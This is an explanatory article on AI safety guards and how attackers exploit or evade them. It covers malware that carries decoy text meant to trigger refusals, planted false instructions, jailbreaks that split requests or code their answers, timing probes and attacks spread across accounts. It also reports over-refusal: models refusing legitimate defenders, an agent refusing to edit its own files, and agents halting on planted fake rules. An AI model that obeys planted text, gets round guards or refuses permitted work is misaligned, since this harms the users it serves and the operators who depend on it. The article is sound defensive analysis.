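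Better evidence of an effect comes from Cohen, a researcher at the software security company JFrog, who gave several AI models the file from an infected package in the same campaign as Hades. The package's decoy resembled classified documents about weapon systems.

| Model | How Cohen used it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Every mode tested, including the chatbot and Claude Code | Blocked |
| Gemini | API | Blocked |
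| Gemini | Chatbot | Caught the malware |
| ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen | Various | Caught the malware and the planted text |

In the blocked cases, Cohen saw the model correctly begin to point out the suspicious code, and even the decoy, before the guard replaced its unfinished reply with a refusal. A more capable model behind the same guard would therefore have offered no better protection.

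The test shows that a file from a real attack can stop an AI model from delivering an analysis. It is weaker evidence that the decoy caused this, because Cohen reports no run without the decoy. Anthropic's guards also screen for offensive cybersecurity, so the malicious code alone might have caused some of the blocks. Cohen doesn't report the number of runs per test, and expects the results to change as companies adjust their guards.

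Cohen also did not test a commercial malware scanner. Such a product might use several models, strip out comments before a model reads the file, or send the file to a person if a model refuses to analyze it. Nobody has published a record of a scanner refusing to analyze an infected file and then approving it, which would be needed to show that the attack had fooled a product.

Endor Labs' *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens* reports that the company quarantined six Hades packages within 30 minutes of publication. Socket's AI scanner flagged another package in the campaign, but that package contained only a launcher, without the file that held the decoy, so the detection shows little about how well the scanner resists decoys.

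### What Talos measured

Talos, Cisco's threat research group, studied a larger set of 84 malware samples from four families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026 (Fetterman, 2026, *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*). All of them contained text meant to influence AI analysis. The most effective techniques shifted the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs.

This figure describes the most successful techniques, so a typical one would do worse. Talos's category also covers any embedded text meant to influence automated analysis, including false instructions, so the figure isn't a refusal rate. The earliest family, FRUITSHELL, was a short script that gave an attacker remote control of a computer. It included a comment telling AI systems that it only generated prime numbers and needed no analysis, though it contained no code for generating them.

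Over the next 15 months, Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts from at least four attackers. The copying shows how easily the technique spreads, but not that it works, since attackers can copy a comment without testing it.

The collection also can't show how common such malware is, because Talos went looking for it. Fetterman's *Introducing CAIRN* (2026) describes the search toolkit, which has up to 24 filters for AI-related traces, including one for text addressed to AI analysis systems. Malware without such traces wouldn't enter the collection, and the filters may miss decoys with unfamiliar wording.

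Scanning a file several times may add little protection, because a guard that flags a decoy once may flag it every time, as the blocks across all of Cohen's Claude tests suggest. If every run were independent, an attack with a 35% success rate would succeed on all three of three scans only about 4% of the time (0.35³). If the runs are not independent, a scan with a different company's model is more useful than a repeat, although planted text can cause refusals on many models at once, as the invented restrictions that Li and colleagues tested show.

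### A refusal is not a clean verdict

Zscaler says a scanner should escalate any file it refuses to analyse and never mark it as safe. Cohen likewise treats a refusal as a missing result, and recommends sending the file to a conventional scanner, a sandbox (a sealed-off environment where it can run safely) or a person.

The more often the scanner refuses clean files, the greater the rule's drawbacks. Suppose a company scans 10,000 files, of which 100 are malicious. The scanner refuses to analyse 35 of the malicious files because they contain decoys. It also mistakenly refuses 198 of the 9,900 clean files (2%), for a total of 233 refusals.

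| What the company does with refused files | Malicious files approved | Clean files blocked | Files sent for further checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats them as clean | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| Blocks them all | 0 | 198 | 0 |
| Escalates them all | 0, if the further checks catch them | 0, if the further checks clear them | 233 |

The table leaves out any malicious files that the model reads and wrongly approves, because a rule about refusals does nothing for those.

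Escalation affects only 2.3% of the files. A refusal is useful evidence because it raises the chance that a file is malicious from 1% to about 15% (35/233). The model refuses malicious files 17.5 times as often as clean ones.

Reviewing the files is manageable if part of the work is automated. An analyst spending 20 minutes per file would need about 78 hours for 233 files. If an automated check first cleared 90% of the clean files and none of the malicious ones, about 55 files would remain, which would take about 18 hours.

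Malware is often much rarer than one file in 100. With only 10 malicious files and the same refusal rates, the scanner would still refuse about 203 files, but fewer than 2% of them would contain malware. A refusal would then be a poor reason to block a file, but escalating the file would still make sense, because the extra work would be about the same and a single infected package can expose a whole company's credentials.

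The software that runs the scanner has to recognise refusals before it can escalate them, including any marked "succeeded", as in Anthropic's batch service. A safe program approves a file only when it receives an explicit verdict on the whole file, so an empty reply, an error or an incomplete analysis also leads to further checks.

Escalation also takes time, and Bianco (2026) warns in *Sorry, I can’t help with that* that an attacker already inside a network may finish the attack during the wait for a person. The delay matters less for a package that nobody has installed yet, because the company can hold the file until the checks are complete. Zscaler recommends a waiting period for all newly released packages, which would leave time for these checks.

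### Why the decoy is itself evidence

Malware authors can encrypt or scramble malicious code, as long as the program can restore the code when it runs. The Hades malware, for example, kept 16 of its components encrypted until it started. But a decoy meant to trigger a refusal has to stay readable, because a guard won't react to text it can't recognise. Fetterman argues that text aimed at AI analysis is therefore always detectable.

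A scanner can exploit this by searching a file's comments and other text for material that doesn't belong there. A package for formatting dates, for example, should not contain a request for weapons instructions or a message to AI analysts. Cohen recommends treating such text as a warning sign whatever the model concludes about the rest of the file. For the attacker, a more obviously dangerous decoy is then more likely to trigger a guard but also easier to find.

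Text meant to trigger refusals is detectable, but not every scanner will detect it. A search for exact phrases would have found the nine scripts that copied FRUITSHELL's comment, but would miss a reworded version. A broader search would also flag legitimate files, such as biology software, test data for guards, and projects with instructions for AI coding assistants. Finding such text is therefore a good reason to examine a file more closely, but doesn't prove that the file is malicious.

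A scanner can also remove comments before the model reads the code. This would defeat the decoys in the Hades packages and GuardBreaker, but an attacker could move the text into data that the program stores but never uses. The scanner should keep the removed comments and check them separately, because they may contain evidence of an attack.

Cohen, Zscaler and Fetterman all recommend separating the file from the scanner's own instructions, so that the model treats everything in the file as evidence and never as an order. This should help against false instructions, but it may do much less against decoys, because a separate guard can flag the dangerous text even when the scanner has clearly labelled it as evidence.

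### What conventional scanning still catches

Decoys have no effect on checks that don't use a language model. Socket calls the Hades comment "not a magical bypass against static detection" and lists several methods that still work:

- Pattern rules search files for known pieces of malicious code.
- Entropy checks measure how random the data looks, which helps to find encrypted or compressed code.
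- Parsers convert code into a map of its operations, which usually leaves out the comments.
- Behavioural rules look for suspicious actions, such as downloading a program and running it without the user's knowledge.

The package that Cohen tested had warning signs that were plain even without a model. It supposedly contained only type definitions, which describe data and don't need to run anything, but during installation it launched a program that unpacked a large scrambled text and ran it as code. The package also required Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, for no obvious reason. Endor Labs noticed a similar sign in the Hades packages, which the attackers had uploaded to PyPI with Bun instead of the standard Python tools.

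Conventional checks have gaps too. Some Hades packages hid their launch code in compiled files, so a check of the readable Python code would have missed it. The package that contained only a launcher searched the computer for the malicious file, which could defeat a rule that requires both to be in the same package. Valid digital certificates of origin did not prove that a package was safe, because the malware could generate them from inside a company's own publishing system.

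These gaps are a reason not to rely on AI scanners alone, though Fetterman advises continuing to use them. ESET's Juraj Janosik told Markovic that some other layers of defence may be cheaper and more reliable than complex AI models. Those layers also need to check files that the model has approved, because a successful false instruction produces an ordinary "clean" verdict rather than a refusal that could be escalated.

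## Telling a real danger from a planted trigger

If a model refuses to analyse a file, a malware scanner can hold the file until something else has checked it. But a chat assistant or an agent usually has to respond at once, so its safeguards need a way to tell whether alarming text is a real danger.

Suppose the study app's guard flags a paragraph asking how to grow a dangerous virus. The paragraph could have reached the model in several ways.

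| Where the paragraph is | What the student wants | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| She typed it as her question | Instructions for growing the virus | Refuse |
| Her notes quote it from a criminal trial | An explanation of the trial | Explain the trial without giving instructions |
| Somebody planted it in her shared notes | A summary of a lecture on blood pressure | Summarise the lecture and warn her about the paragraph |

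The words are the same in every row, so a guard that reads only those words can't respond correctly to all of them. Bayes' rule shows what other evidence has to do:

odds of a real request after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if real) / P(evidence if planted)

If an attacker copies the wording of a real request, the last fraction equals 1 for the words themselves, so they don't change the odds. Reading the paragraph more carefully won't help. The defence needs facts that are harder to copy, such as where the text came from, what the answer would provide, what happens inside the model and who is asking.

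### Where the text came from

The app's software can record which text the student typed and which it took from a file. If it keeps that record outside the text, a planted paragraph can't alter it. A request for a virus is much weaker evidence about the student's intentions when it appears in a file she only wanted summarised than when it appears in her own message.

But the record shows how text arrived, not who wrote it. If she pastes the shared notes into the chat, the planted paragraph arrives as part of her message. A guard also can't ignore files, because a jailbreaker would then put the harmful request in a file and ask the model to answer it. The text's origin is useful only when combined with what the user asked the model to do with the file.

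Models are unreliable at judging where text comes from. Ye and colleagues found that text imitating a model's reasoning passed for the real thing. Models can also be too suspicious. *1GC-7RC* (2026), a test of how well AI agents do machine learning research, reports that in April 2026 Claude Opus 4.7 occasionally mistook its own workspace files for untrusted third-party code. It called for a malware check and refused to edit the files, so it made no progress on the task. The researchers added a note to every tested agent's prompt saying that the files belonged to the agent. An attacker could write the same note, so a system exposed to attack should get this information from a source such as the file permissions.

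Knowing where text came from is more useful for deciding whether it has authority. *INFUSE* (2026), a prompt injection test for agents, describes agents that stop work because they accept a fake business rule planted in the material they read. A web page has no authority to set the operator's rules, so software that tracks origins could reject even a plausible rule found there without judging its content.

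### What the answer would provide

A summary of the blood pressure lecture is harmless even if the notes contain a request for a virus. A guard that judged only the summary would let the summary through. But attackers can disguise harmful replies too, either by adding refusal phrases, which mislead some output guards, or in other ways.

Anthropic ran into this with its Constitutional Classifiers, guards trained on artificial examples generated from written rules about what is allowed. An earlier version used separate guards for inputs and outputs. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways attackers got round it. Some split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces and had the model reassemble them. Others had the model disguise its answer, for example by calling dangerous chemicals food flavourings, so that the reply looked innocent when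 read without the question. These tricks also make the model less capable. One such attack cut Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond from 74% to 32%, and another cut it to 49%.

The researchers replaced the input guard with an "exchange classifier", which checks the prompt and then, as the model writes its reply, keeps checking the reply together with the conversation that led to it. This made codes easier to spot but used 50% more computing than the earlier pair of guards. They reduced the computing needed by screening in two stages. A lightweight classifier reads everything, and a more computationally demanding one reads only what the first flags. The system can tolerate many false positives from the first classifier because its flags lead to a second check rather than a refusal.

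In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a simple classifier that uses numbers the model has already computed while reading and writing:

p = σ(W·ψ + b)

Here ψ is the list of numbers that make up the model's internal activity at one token, W holds a learned weight for each number, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a probability of harm. For a mid-sized open model, the researchers calculate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. In training, they averaged the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens so that one odd token wouldn't get a whole conversation flagged as harmful.

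If the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange. The system then combines the two raw scores, weighting the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. The combination works better than either alone because the two tend to make different mistakes.

| System | Computing cost (earlier version = 100) | High-risk attacks found | Share of real traffic refused |
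|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output guards | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier alone | 150 | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Two stages, both separate classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

A high-risk attack got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system for bounties of up to $35,000, and none got answers to all eight questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the system adds roughly 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4.

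The cost saving is well established, but the gain in robustness is less certain. If the final system had been just as vulnerable as the earlier guards, there would still have been about a 12% chance of testers finding at most one high-risk attack. Anthropic also changed the bounty rules and half of the questions between tests. Bounty hunters also miss some attacks. Experts outside the programme used automated tools to find universal jailbreaks (methods that work on most questions in a subject) for the two-stage system in the third row.

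Anthropic measures its 87% drop in refusals, to a rate of 0.05%, from the 0.38% published for its original system. Measured from the 0.073% in the table, the drop is about a third, and the two intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The 0.05% comes from a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025. It counts every flagged query, including any harmful ones, so the rate for harmless queries is probably slightly lower. It also covers only one group of subjects, and guards for other subjects add more false positives.

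Nobody has reported testing this system with planted triggers. Its two-stage design should help, since bait that sets off the probe also has to trigger the second stage. But the exchange classifier checks the prompt before there is any reply, so bait could set it off even if the model would have ignored it. The classifier also reads both sides of the conversation, and the same context that exposes "food flavourings" as a code could make an innocent summary look like a coded answer to the planted request. Averaging over several tokens may reduce the effect of a short trigger string, but it won't do much against a whole paragraph.

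An attacker could also use bait to raise the cost of running the system. The probe normally escalates about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, so if bait made it escalate everything, the second stage would run about 18 times as often.

### Why most alarms are false

A false-positive rate of 0.05% sounds negligible, but real dangers are rarer still. Suppose again that a service handles a million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. Its guard detects 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest. The share of alarms that are real is

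(0.95 × 100) / (0.95 × 100 + 0.0005 × 999,900) = 95 / 595 ≈ 16%

Suppose an attacker then adds 1,000 harmless exchanges containing bait that sets off the guard 95% of the time. These produce 950 more false alarms, and the share of alarms that are real falls to 95 out of 1,545, or about 6%.

| Traffic | Real alarms | Ordinary false alarms | False alarms from bait | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
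| No bait | 95 | 500 | 0 | 16% |
| 1,000 baited exchanges | 95 | 500 | 950 | 6% |
| The same, with a second check that clears 90% of alarms from bait | 95 | 500 | 95 | 14% |

The baited exchanges make up 0.1% of the traffic but cause 61% of the alarms. The attacker can do this with one web page if 1,000 people's assistants read it. A reviewer now has to check 1,545 alarms instead of 595 to find the same 95 dangers.

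Even if an alarm has only a 6% chance of being real, it makes a real danger about 600 times as likely as it was before. That justifies another check but is a weak basis for suspending an account. The check in the last row helps only if it keeps the real alarms. If it also dismissed 10% of those, nine or ten harmful exchanges that the guard had caught would get through.

The example also shows why an operator can't rely on a false-positive rate measured on ordinary traffic. If somebody starts planting text that the guard flags, a rate of 0.05% in December could be far higher in January, even if the guard hasn't changed.

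### What happens inside the model

A model can refuse a request even though its internal activity marks the request as harmless. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found this in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* by recording the activity of open models at the last token of the user's instruction and at the end of the whole prompt, after the formatting that closes the user's turn.

At the end of the instruction, requests clustered by whether they were harmful, but at the end of the prompt they clustered by whether the model went on to refuse them. A harmless request that the model wrongly refused was therefore grouped with harmless requests at the first point and with refused requests at the second.

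To test whether the two signals were separate, Zhao and colleagues asked models to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether a request could cause harm. They then altered the models' activity while the models processed harmless requests. Pushing the activity in the direction associated with harmfulness changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Pushing it in the direction associated with refusal generally left the answer at "No", but this result is harder to interpret because "No" is also the kind of word that refusals contain. In reply to a reader's question, the researchers accepted that the refusal direction may simply produce such words, without any deeper decision to decline.

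Zhao and colleagues also turned the harmfulness signal into a detector called Latent Guard. They report that it was right 75% of the time on jailbreaks that used persuasion against Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests barely changed the signal.

*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) warns against trying to fix false refusals by suppressing refusal in general. Removing a single direction from a model's activity cut its refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%. But wrongly refused requests overlapped along this direction with requests the model had answered. Removing it would therefore weaken real protection without addressing what sets the wrongly refused requests apart.

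A defender could look for cases where the model refuses but its harmfulness signal stays low. This might expose an optimised string of gibberish, or an invented court order that makes an innocent question seem forbidden. It seems less likely to expose the decoys in the Hades malware, because a request for weapons instructions is harmful text no matter who planted it. The signal could correctly detect a dangerous request and still not show that the user never made it.

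All of this is untested. The main experiments used plain instructions without planted text, and the signal appeared at the end of the user's instruction, which may be far from a paragraph planted in a file. The harmfulness direction also varied between types of danger, so a detector may need several directions. A low reading doesn't prove that a request is harmless, since *HARC* (2026) reports that jailbreaks work by suppressing both signals before the model starts to answer. If a system released every refused request with a low reading, jailbreakers could try to lower the reading to get harmful requests through.

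*HARC* proposes training models so that the two signals rise and fall together. That may well make jailbreaks harder, but it would probably also make mismatches rarer, and those mismatches could reveal a false trigger. A publisher that uses a model through an API usually can't read its internal activity, so only the provider could check for mismatches.

### Who is asking

The same request can be reasonable from a hospital's security team and dangerous from a stranger, and models have often handled this badly. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), a study from the data company Scale AI, examined 2,390 prompts from a US competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every prompt came from a defender, yet the models refused 12.2% of them. The rate was 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for Llama 3.3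 70B.

The models refused most often on tasks where defenders arguably most needed help. They refused 43.8% of requests about making systems harder to attack and 34.3% of those about analysing malware, but none about reading logs. They also refused 30.5% of prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", 2.72 times the 11.2% rate for other prompts. But refusals depended on more than these words. A classifier that used a numerical summary of each prompt's meaning predicted refusals much better than one that used only the attack vocabulary and claims of permission.

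Saying that the work was authorised didn't help. The models refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned the defending team, the competition or permission, compared with 11.6% of the rest. Campbell and colleagues suggest that such claims resemble jailbreaks or confirm that the subject is sensitive. When they removed the claims from the refused prompts, the first group's refusal rate fell to 13.7%. Some of that fall may be chance, because a model that refuses a prompt once will sometimes answer it later, and the researchers don't report resubmitting the prompts unchanged.

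The study's most striking figure, a 50% refusal rate for prompts with both attack vocabulary and a claim of permission, is also its weakest, because the published percentages imply that there were only about ten such prompts. The 12.2% figure depends on a search for phrases and counts deflections and vague advice as well as flat refusals. All three models date from 2024, so the rates don't describe current ones.

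In a summary of the work, Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, argues that authorisation should be a signal from the system instead of text in a prompt. The largest AI companies now offer something close to this. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a programme in February that gives vetted defenders fewer refusals. By May it had three levels of access, and OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows the same requests getting different answers at each:

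- An ordinary user who asked for a working demonstration of a published software flaw got a warning or an offer of safer help.
- A verified defender got the demonstration, but not help with trying it on a live target.
- GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI trained mainly to be more permissive and not more capable, would also run the test on the target.

OpenAI has since added Blue and Red tiers to the scheme, in August, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. In November it released GPT-6 Cyber, at first to a small number of approved customers, because of fears that attackers could use it to make their attacks much more powerful, according to Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*. OpenAI says in *GPT‑6 Cyber* that it trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set.

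Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* also has three tiers.

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack tools | Organisations, for up to 75 users |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users, after a review involving the US government |

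Individuals must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations provide registration details, and those that want Red Team Access also need evidence of their security work, such as accreditation or a redacted test report. From 15 December 2026, even the lowest tier will require logins that resist phishing and will no longer accept long-lived API keys. These rules matter because anyone who steals a verified account gets its owner's permissions. Some activities, such as extortion and mass destruction of data, remain banned in every tier. Anthropic also warns that its safeguards may still block approved work.

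Verification is much better evidence than a typed claim, but it only establishes the user's identity, and a genuine scientist can still be working on a dangerous project. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development.

Verification has a more basic limit against planted triggers, because it identifies who is asking, not who wrote the text the model is reading. Relaxing cybersecurity safeguards for a malware analyst should make bait about hacking less effective, but attackers can choose another subject. The Hades decoys reportedly asked about biological and nuclear weapons. A cybersecurity programme doesn't relax safeguards on those subjects, so the decoys might still get a fully verified analyst blocked. Verification may even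 help an attacker who plants instructions instead of bait, because the model would read them on an account with looser safeguards.

### Making a broad guard narrower

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a very broad biology guard because its tests suggested that the model could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon. Waiting for a more precise guard would have delayed the release of the whole model by weeks.

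For the August 2026 revision, Anthropic added detailed descriptions of harmless uses to the guard's rules and consulted experts inside and outside the company. Asking Fable 5 to interpret lab results or explain symptoms is now far less likely to trigger a fallback, and clinicians get more help too.

The reported 85% drop in biology fallbacks indicates how broad the original guard was. If the new guard still catches every request Anthropic wants to catch, at least 85% of the original fallbacks in the company's tests were unnecessary by its own standards. The figure doesn't show how many of the remaining fallbacks are mistakes.

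The policy also determines what counts as a mistake. A vaccine developer who has to grow a pathogen would call a fallback a false positive, but under Anthropic's rules the guard is working correctly, because the same work could help make a weapon. Anthropic has since introduced a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives professionals more permissive biology safeguards on its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, but not on Fable.

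A narrower guard should prevent many accidental triggers, such as the disease-related tool names that set off the original guard. It offers less protection against deliberate triggers, because an attacker can plant text that is plainly about weapons, which Anthropic wants the guard to keep catching.

### What over-refusal tests measure

Researchers test for false positives with collections of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as the widely used XSTest and OR-Bench. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) tested models on 214 safe prompts from XSTest and 962 from OR-Bench. Another model labelled each reply as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal, and the score was the share of prompts refused either directly or indirectly. The alarming words in such tests are part of the user's own question, so they correspond to an innocent version of the first row in the table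 about the virus rather than to bait.

Agents need a different test, because they may not learn whether an action is allowed until partway through a task. *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) includes four versions of each of 1,000 tasks: ordinary and permitted, risky-looking but permitted, routine-looking but forbidden, and openly harmful. The versions use the same tools and a similar sequence of steps, which makes it easier to tell excessive caution from lack of skill. The table shows four of the 17 set-ups tested.

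| Model | Completed risky-looking but permitted tasks | Handled routine-looking but forbidden tasks safely |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.1% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, "uncensored" version | 90.2% | 66.4% |

GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3 were equally safe on the forbidden tasks, but Kimi completed twice as many of the permitted ones, so a model can be as safe as GPT-5.5 and still complete more permitted tasks. The uncensored version of Qwen completed 90% of the permitted tasks, which suggests that most of the failures came from caution, but it was also far less likely than the standard version to refuse forbidden ones.

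The researchers then trained a separate model to correct an agent's reasoning just before each action, using what the agent had learned so far. Across ten set-ups, this raised completion of the risky-looking tasks by an average of 18.2 percentage points and safety on the routine-looking ones by 5.4. For GPT-5.5, completion of the risky-looking tasks doubled to 57.8% with no loss on the routine-looking ones, but its safety score across all four versions fell from 99.4% to 95.5%.

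None of these tests measures planted triggers. An *AgentBoundary* task looks risky because of the task itself, not because someone slipped something into a file to stop the agent. *INFUSE* comes closest because it classifies why an agent stopped. The agent may have recognised and rejected an injected instruction, accepted a fake rule or a false error message, or lacked a permission it needed. *INFUSE* treats stopping because of a fake rule as a possible success for the attacker, whereas a simple count of refusals would record it as safe behaviour. But it tests prompt injection, and a fake rule works by persuading the agent, whereas bait can set off a guard that the agent doesn't control.

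A proper test could borrow the matched versions from *AgentBoundary*. It would run each harmless task with and without planted text, and the difference in refusal rates would measure the text's effect. It would also need versions in which the user actually makes the dangerous request. Otherwise a system could get a perfect score by ignoring every sign of danger, much as Steinberg and Gal's robots ignored most real hazards when told to distrust audio.

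## Designing refusals that leak little and fail safely

Even if a guard could distinguish every real danger from a planted trigger, its developer would still have to decide what a refused user sees, how soon the reply arrives, who pays for it, and what happens to any work waiting for the answer.

### Uniform wording

The simplest way to make refusals less informative is to give them all the same text. This removes explanations that confirm a guess, such as MiMo's comment about the item it left out. It can also hide whether a guard or the model refused, but only if software recognises the model's own refusals and replaces them with the standard message. An attacker still learns that the system refused and can measure how long it took.

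*FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) compared a guard that explained its refusals with one that always gave the same message. The guard checked each action an AI agent proposed. The attacker could rewrite the messages and tool results that reached the agent and read everything the guard wrote. Across 474 scenarios with five attempts each, attacks succeeded 95.0% of the time with no guard, 30.3% with the fixed message, and 39.3% with explanations. The explaining guard had instructions not to reveal how it detected problems, but its messages still helped the attacker. The explanations helped honest users little: their tasks succeeded 60.1% of the time during attacks, compared with 58.6% under the fixed message.

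The operator should still record privately which layer refused and why. Otherwise, the operator could credit a guard with refusals that came from the model, the mistake that Zhang and colleagues exposed.

### Equal delays

Villa and colleagues proposed making rejections take as long as successful answers, to hide how early a filter acted. A statistical test found no significant mismatch between DALL·E's real response times and the distributions from which the researchers would draw the delays. However, an attacker who keeps measuring could still detect a mismatch too small to show up in the researchers' sample.

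Another option is to run every safety check on every request and reply only when the slowest has finished. This also hides the order of the checks, but the operator spends compute checking requests it has already decided to refuse. AATMF's *Differential Response Analysis*, an undated entry in a catalogue of attacks on AI, rates constant-time checks and uniform refusals "high" as defences, and random variation and rate limits "medium", but gives no tests to support the ratings.

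### Why random variation averages out

Random variation hides a signal only from someone who measures it a few times. Suppose a system adds a random delay of 0 to 10 seconds to every rejection, and a late filter takes one second longer than an early one. A single measurement says almost nothing about which filter acted. But the average of n measurements varies by only σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of one measurement, here about 2.9 seconds. An attacker comparing two prompts can be confident of the difference once the one-second gap is about three times the random variation in it:

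n = 2 × (3σ / gap)² = 2 × (3 × 2.9 / 1)² ≈ 150

About 150 measurements of each prompt are therefore enough. Doubling the range of the delay would raise that number to about 600, but would also double the average delay for honest users.

An attacker can get the answer even sooner by looking at the shortest time. One in ten early rejections is delayed by less than a second, so it arrives before any late rejection could. If the prompt is being rejected early, an attacker who sends it 44 times has a 99% chance of seeing at least one rejection that fast.

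Attackers can also use averaging against random refusals, because the share of refusals approaches the true refusal probability as they repeat the question. This fails if the system stores its first decision and reuses it. The attacker then has to reword the question to get a new decision, and the new wording may itself change the result.

### Hidden categories

Anthropic's API names the category behind most refusals by its guards. Hiding the category would make it harder to tell which part of a mixed request caused the block.

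The choice of fallback model depends on the refusal category, so it could still reveal that category. Anthropic also charges for refusals in some categories but not others, so the bill would narrow down the reason.

Hiding refusal categories would hurt developers more directly than attackers, because developers use the categories to choose a fallback, look for planted text and report mistakes. Nobody appears to have measured how much hiding them would slow an attacker.

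### Limits on questions and retries

A query limit restricts how many replies an attacker gets but doesn't make each reply less informative. Retries need a limit too. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calculates this for attackers who split a harmful task into permitted requests and send them from accounts that the service can't connect.

In the most favourable case, honest users return through accounts that the service recognises, while attackers use new ones. If nobody can retry, an ideal defence could then stop every attack by blocking some newcomers, while refusing no more than 1% of legitimate requests for the same material. With one retry, 37% of attacks would succeed, and with 15 retries, 92% would. To stop an attacker who retries, the service has to refuse every attempt, but it then also refuses the retries of honest newcomers, which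 uses up the 1% allowance.

On Anthropic's API, refused requests count towards the account's rate limits, so probing uses up an attacker's allowance. Opening another account restores it.

### Linking related questions across accounts

A monitor can look for patterns that no single request reveals. Villa and colleagues suggest watching for runs of very similar requests that alternate between refusal and success. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) found that tracking a user's earlier requests consistently worked better than judging each request alone.

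*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) extends this to many users. Its monitor groups similar conversations from different accounts, and a language model examines the suspicious groups. The researchers tested it on cyberattacks divided among several accounts and hidden in harmless traffic.

| Harmless traffic compared with attack traffic | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
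|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.7% |
| 10 times as much | Across accounts | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 100 times as much | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 times as much | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.5% |

An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests, so some attackers who were caught may already have obtained part of what they wanted. Six testers then attacked successive versions for two months. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people reuse variants of the same jailbreak across accounts. Brown and colleagues say a determined attacker could still hide.

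Sun and colleagues got much less encouraging results when they tested eight practical defences on 91 programming tasks, comparing attackers' requests with legitimate requests for the same functions. Among the defences that refused no more than 1% of those legitimate requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic, the best still let 97.6% of attacks succeed. On new kinds of task, at least 99% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and all succeeded by the second. Even a defence given exact information about what each request provided had to refuse 22% of legitimate requests to stop every attack.

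The two experiments tested different conditions, so their results don't conflict. Brown and colleagues' attackers left similar traces in different accounts, and their monitor could refuse two or three times as many harmless conversations. Sun and colleagues examined the harder case, in which an attacker and an honest user ask for the same thing and only the attacker combines the answers. Both teams built their own test traffic, so neither result shows how often the harder case occurs in practice.

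Other ways of detecting connections have the same weakness. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) proposes searching for requests that share a hidden goal rather than similar wording, but spreading the requests across accounts could defeat this search too. Sun and colleagues conclude that a service needs evidence from outside the requests, such as reliable identity checks, or a real barrier to opening new accounts and retrying.

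Linking accounts also has drawbacks for honest users. Thirty students asking about the same homework could look like a coordinated attack. Linking also makes one person's refusals depend on what other people have asked, and Villa and colleagues point to earlier research in which attack detectors leaked information between users. An attacker could therefore use the system's refusals to infer other people's questions.

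### Anthropic's charge for some refusals

Anthropic charges for some refusals that produce no output, which makes probing more expensive. It says the purpose is to disrupt "attempts to circumvent Anthropic's safeguards at scale". It charges when the guard detects biology, help with competing AI models, or an attempt to extract the model's reasoning, which were the categories with the lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026. Refusals over cybersecurity, general harms or no named category are free if they come before any output. If a guard interrupts an answer in any category, the user pays for the request and the text already written.

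If the model refuses before producing any output, the user pays only for the text sent to it, which is a tiny charge for a short question but can be substantial for a long document. If the request then falls back to another model, the user pays for both attempts. Anthropic credits the extra cost of storing the conversation for the second model, but not the cost of the refused attempt.

Harmful requests are so rare that even a guard with a low false-positive rate can raise mostly false alarms, so most of the people affected may not be attackers. Refusals that Anthropic counts as correct may also hinder a vaccine researcher.

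Victims of planted triggers also face the charge. If someone plants text in a student's shared notes that sets off the biology guard, the owner of the study app's account is charged for the refusal instead of the person who planted the text.

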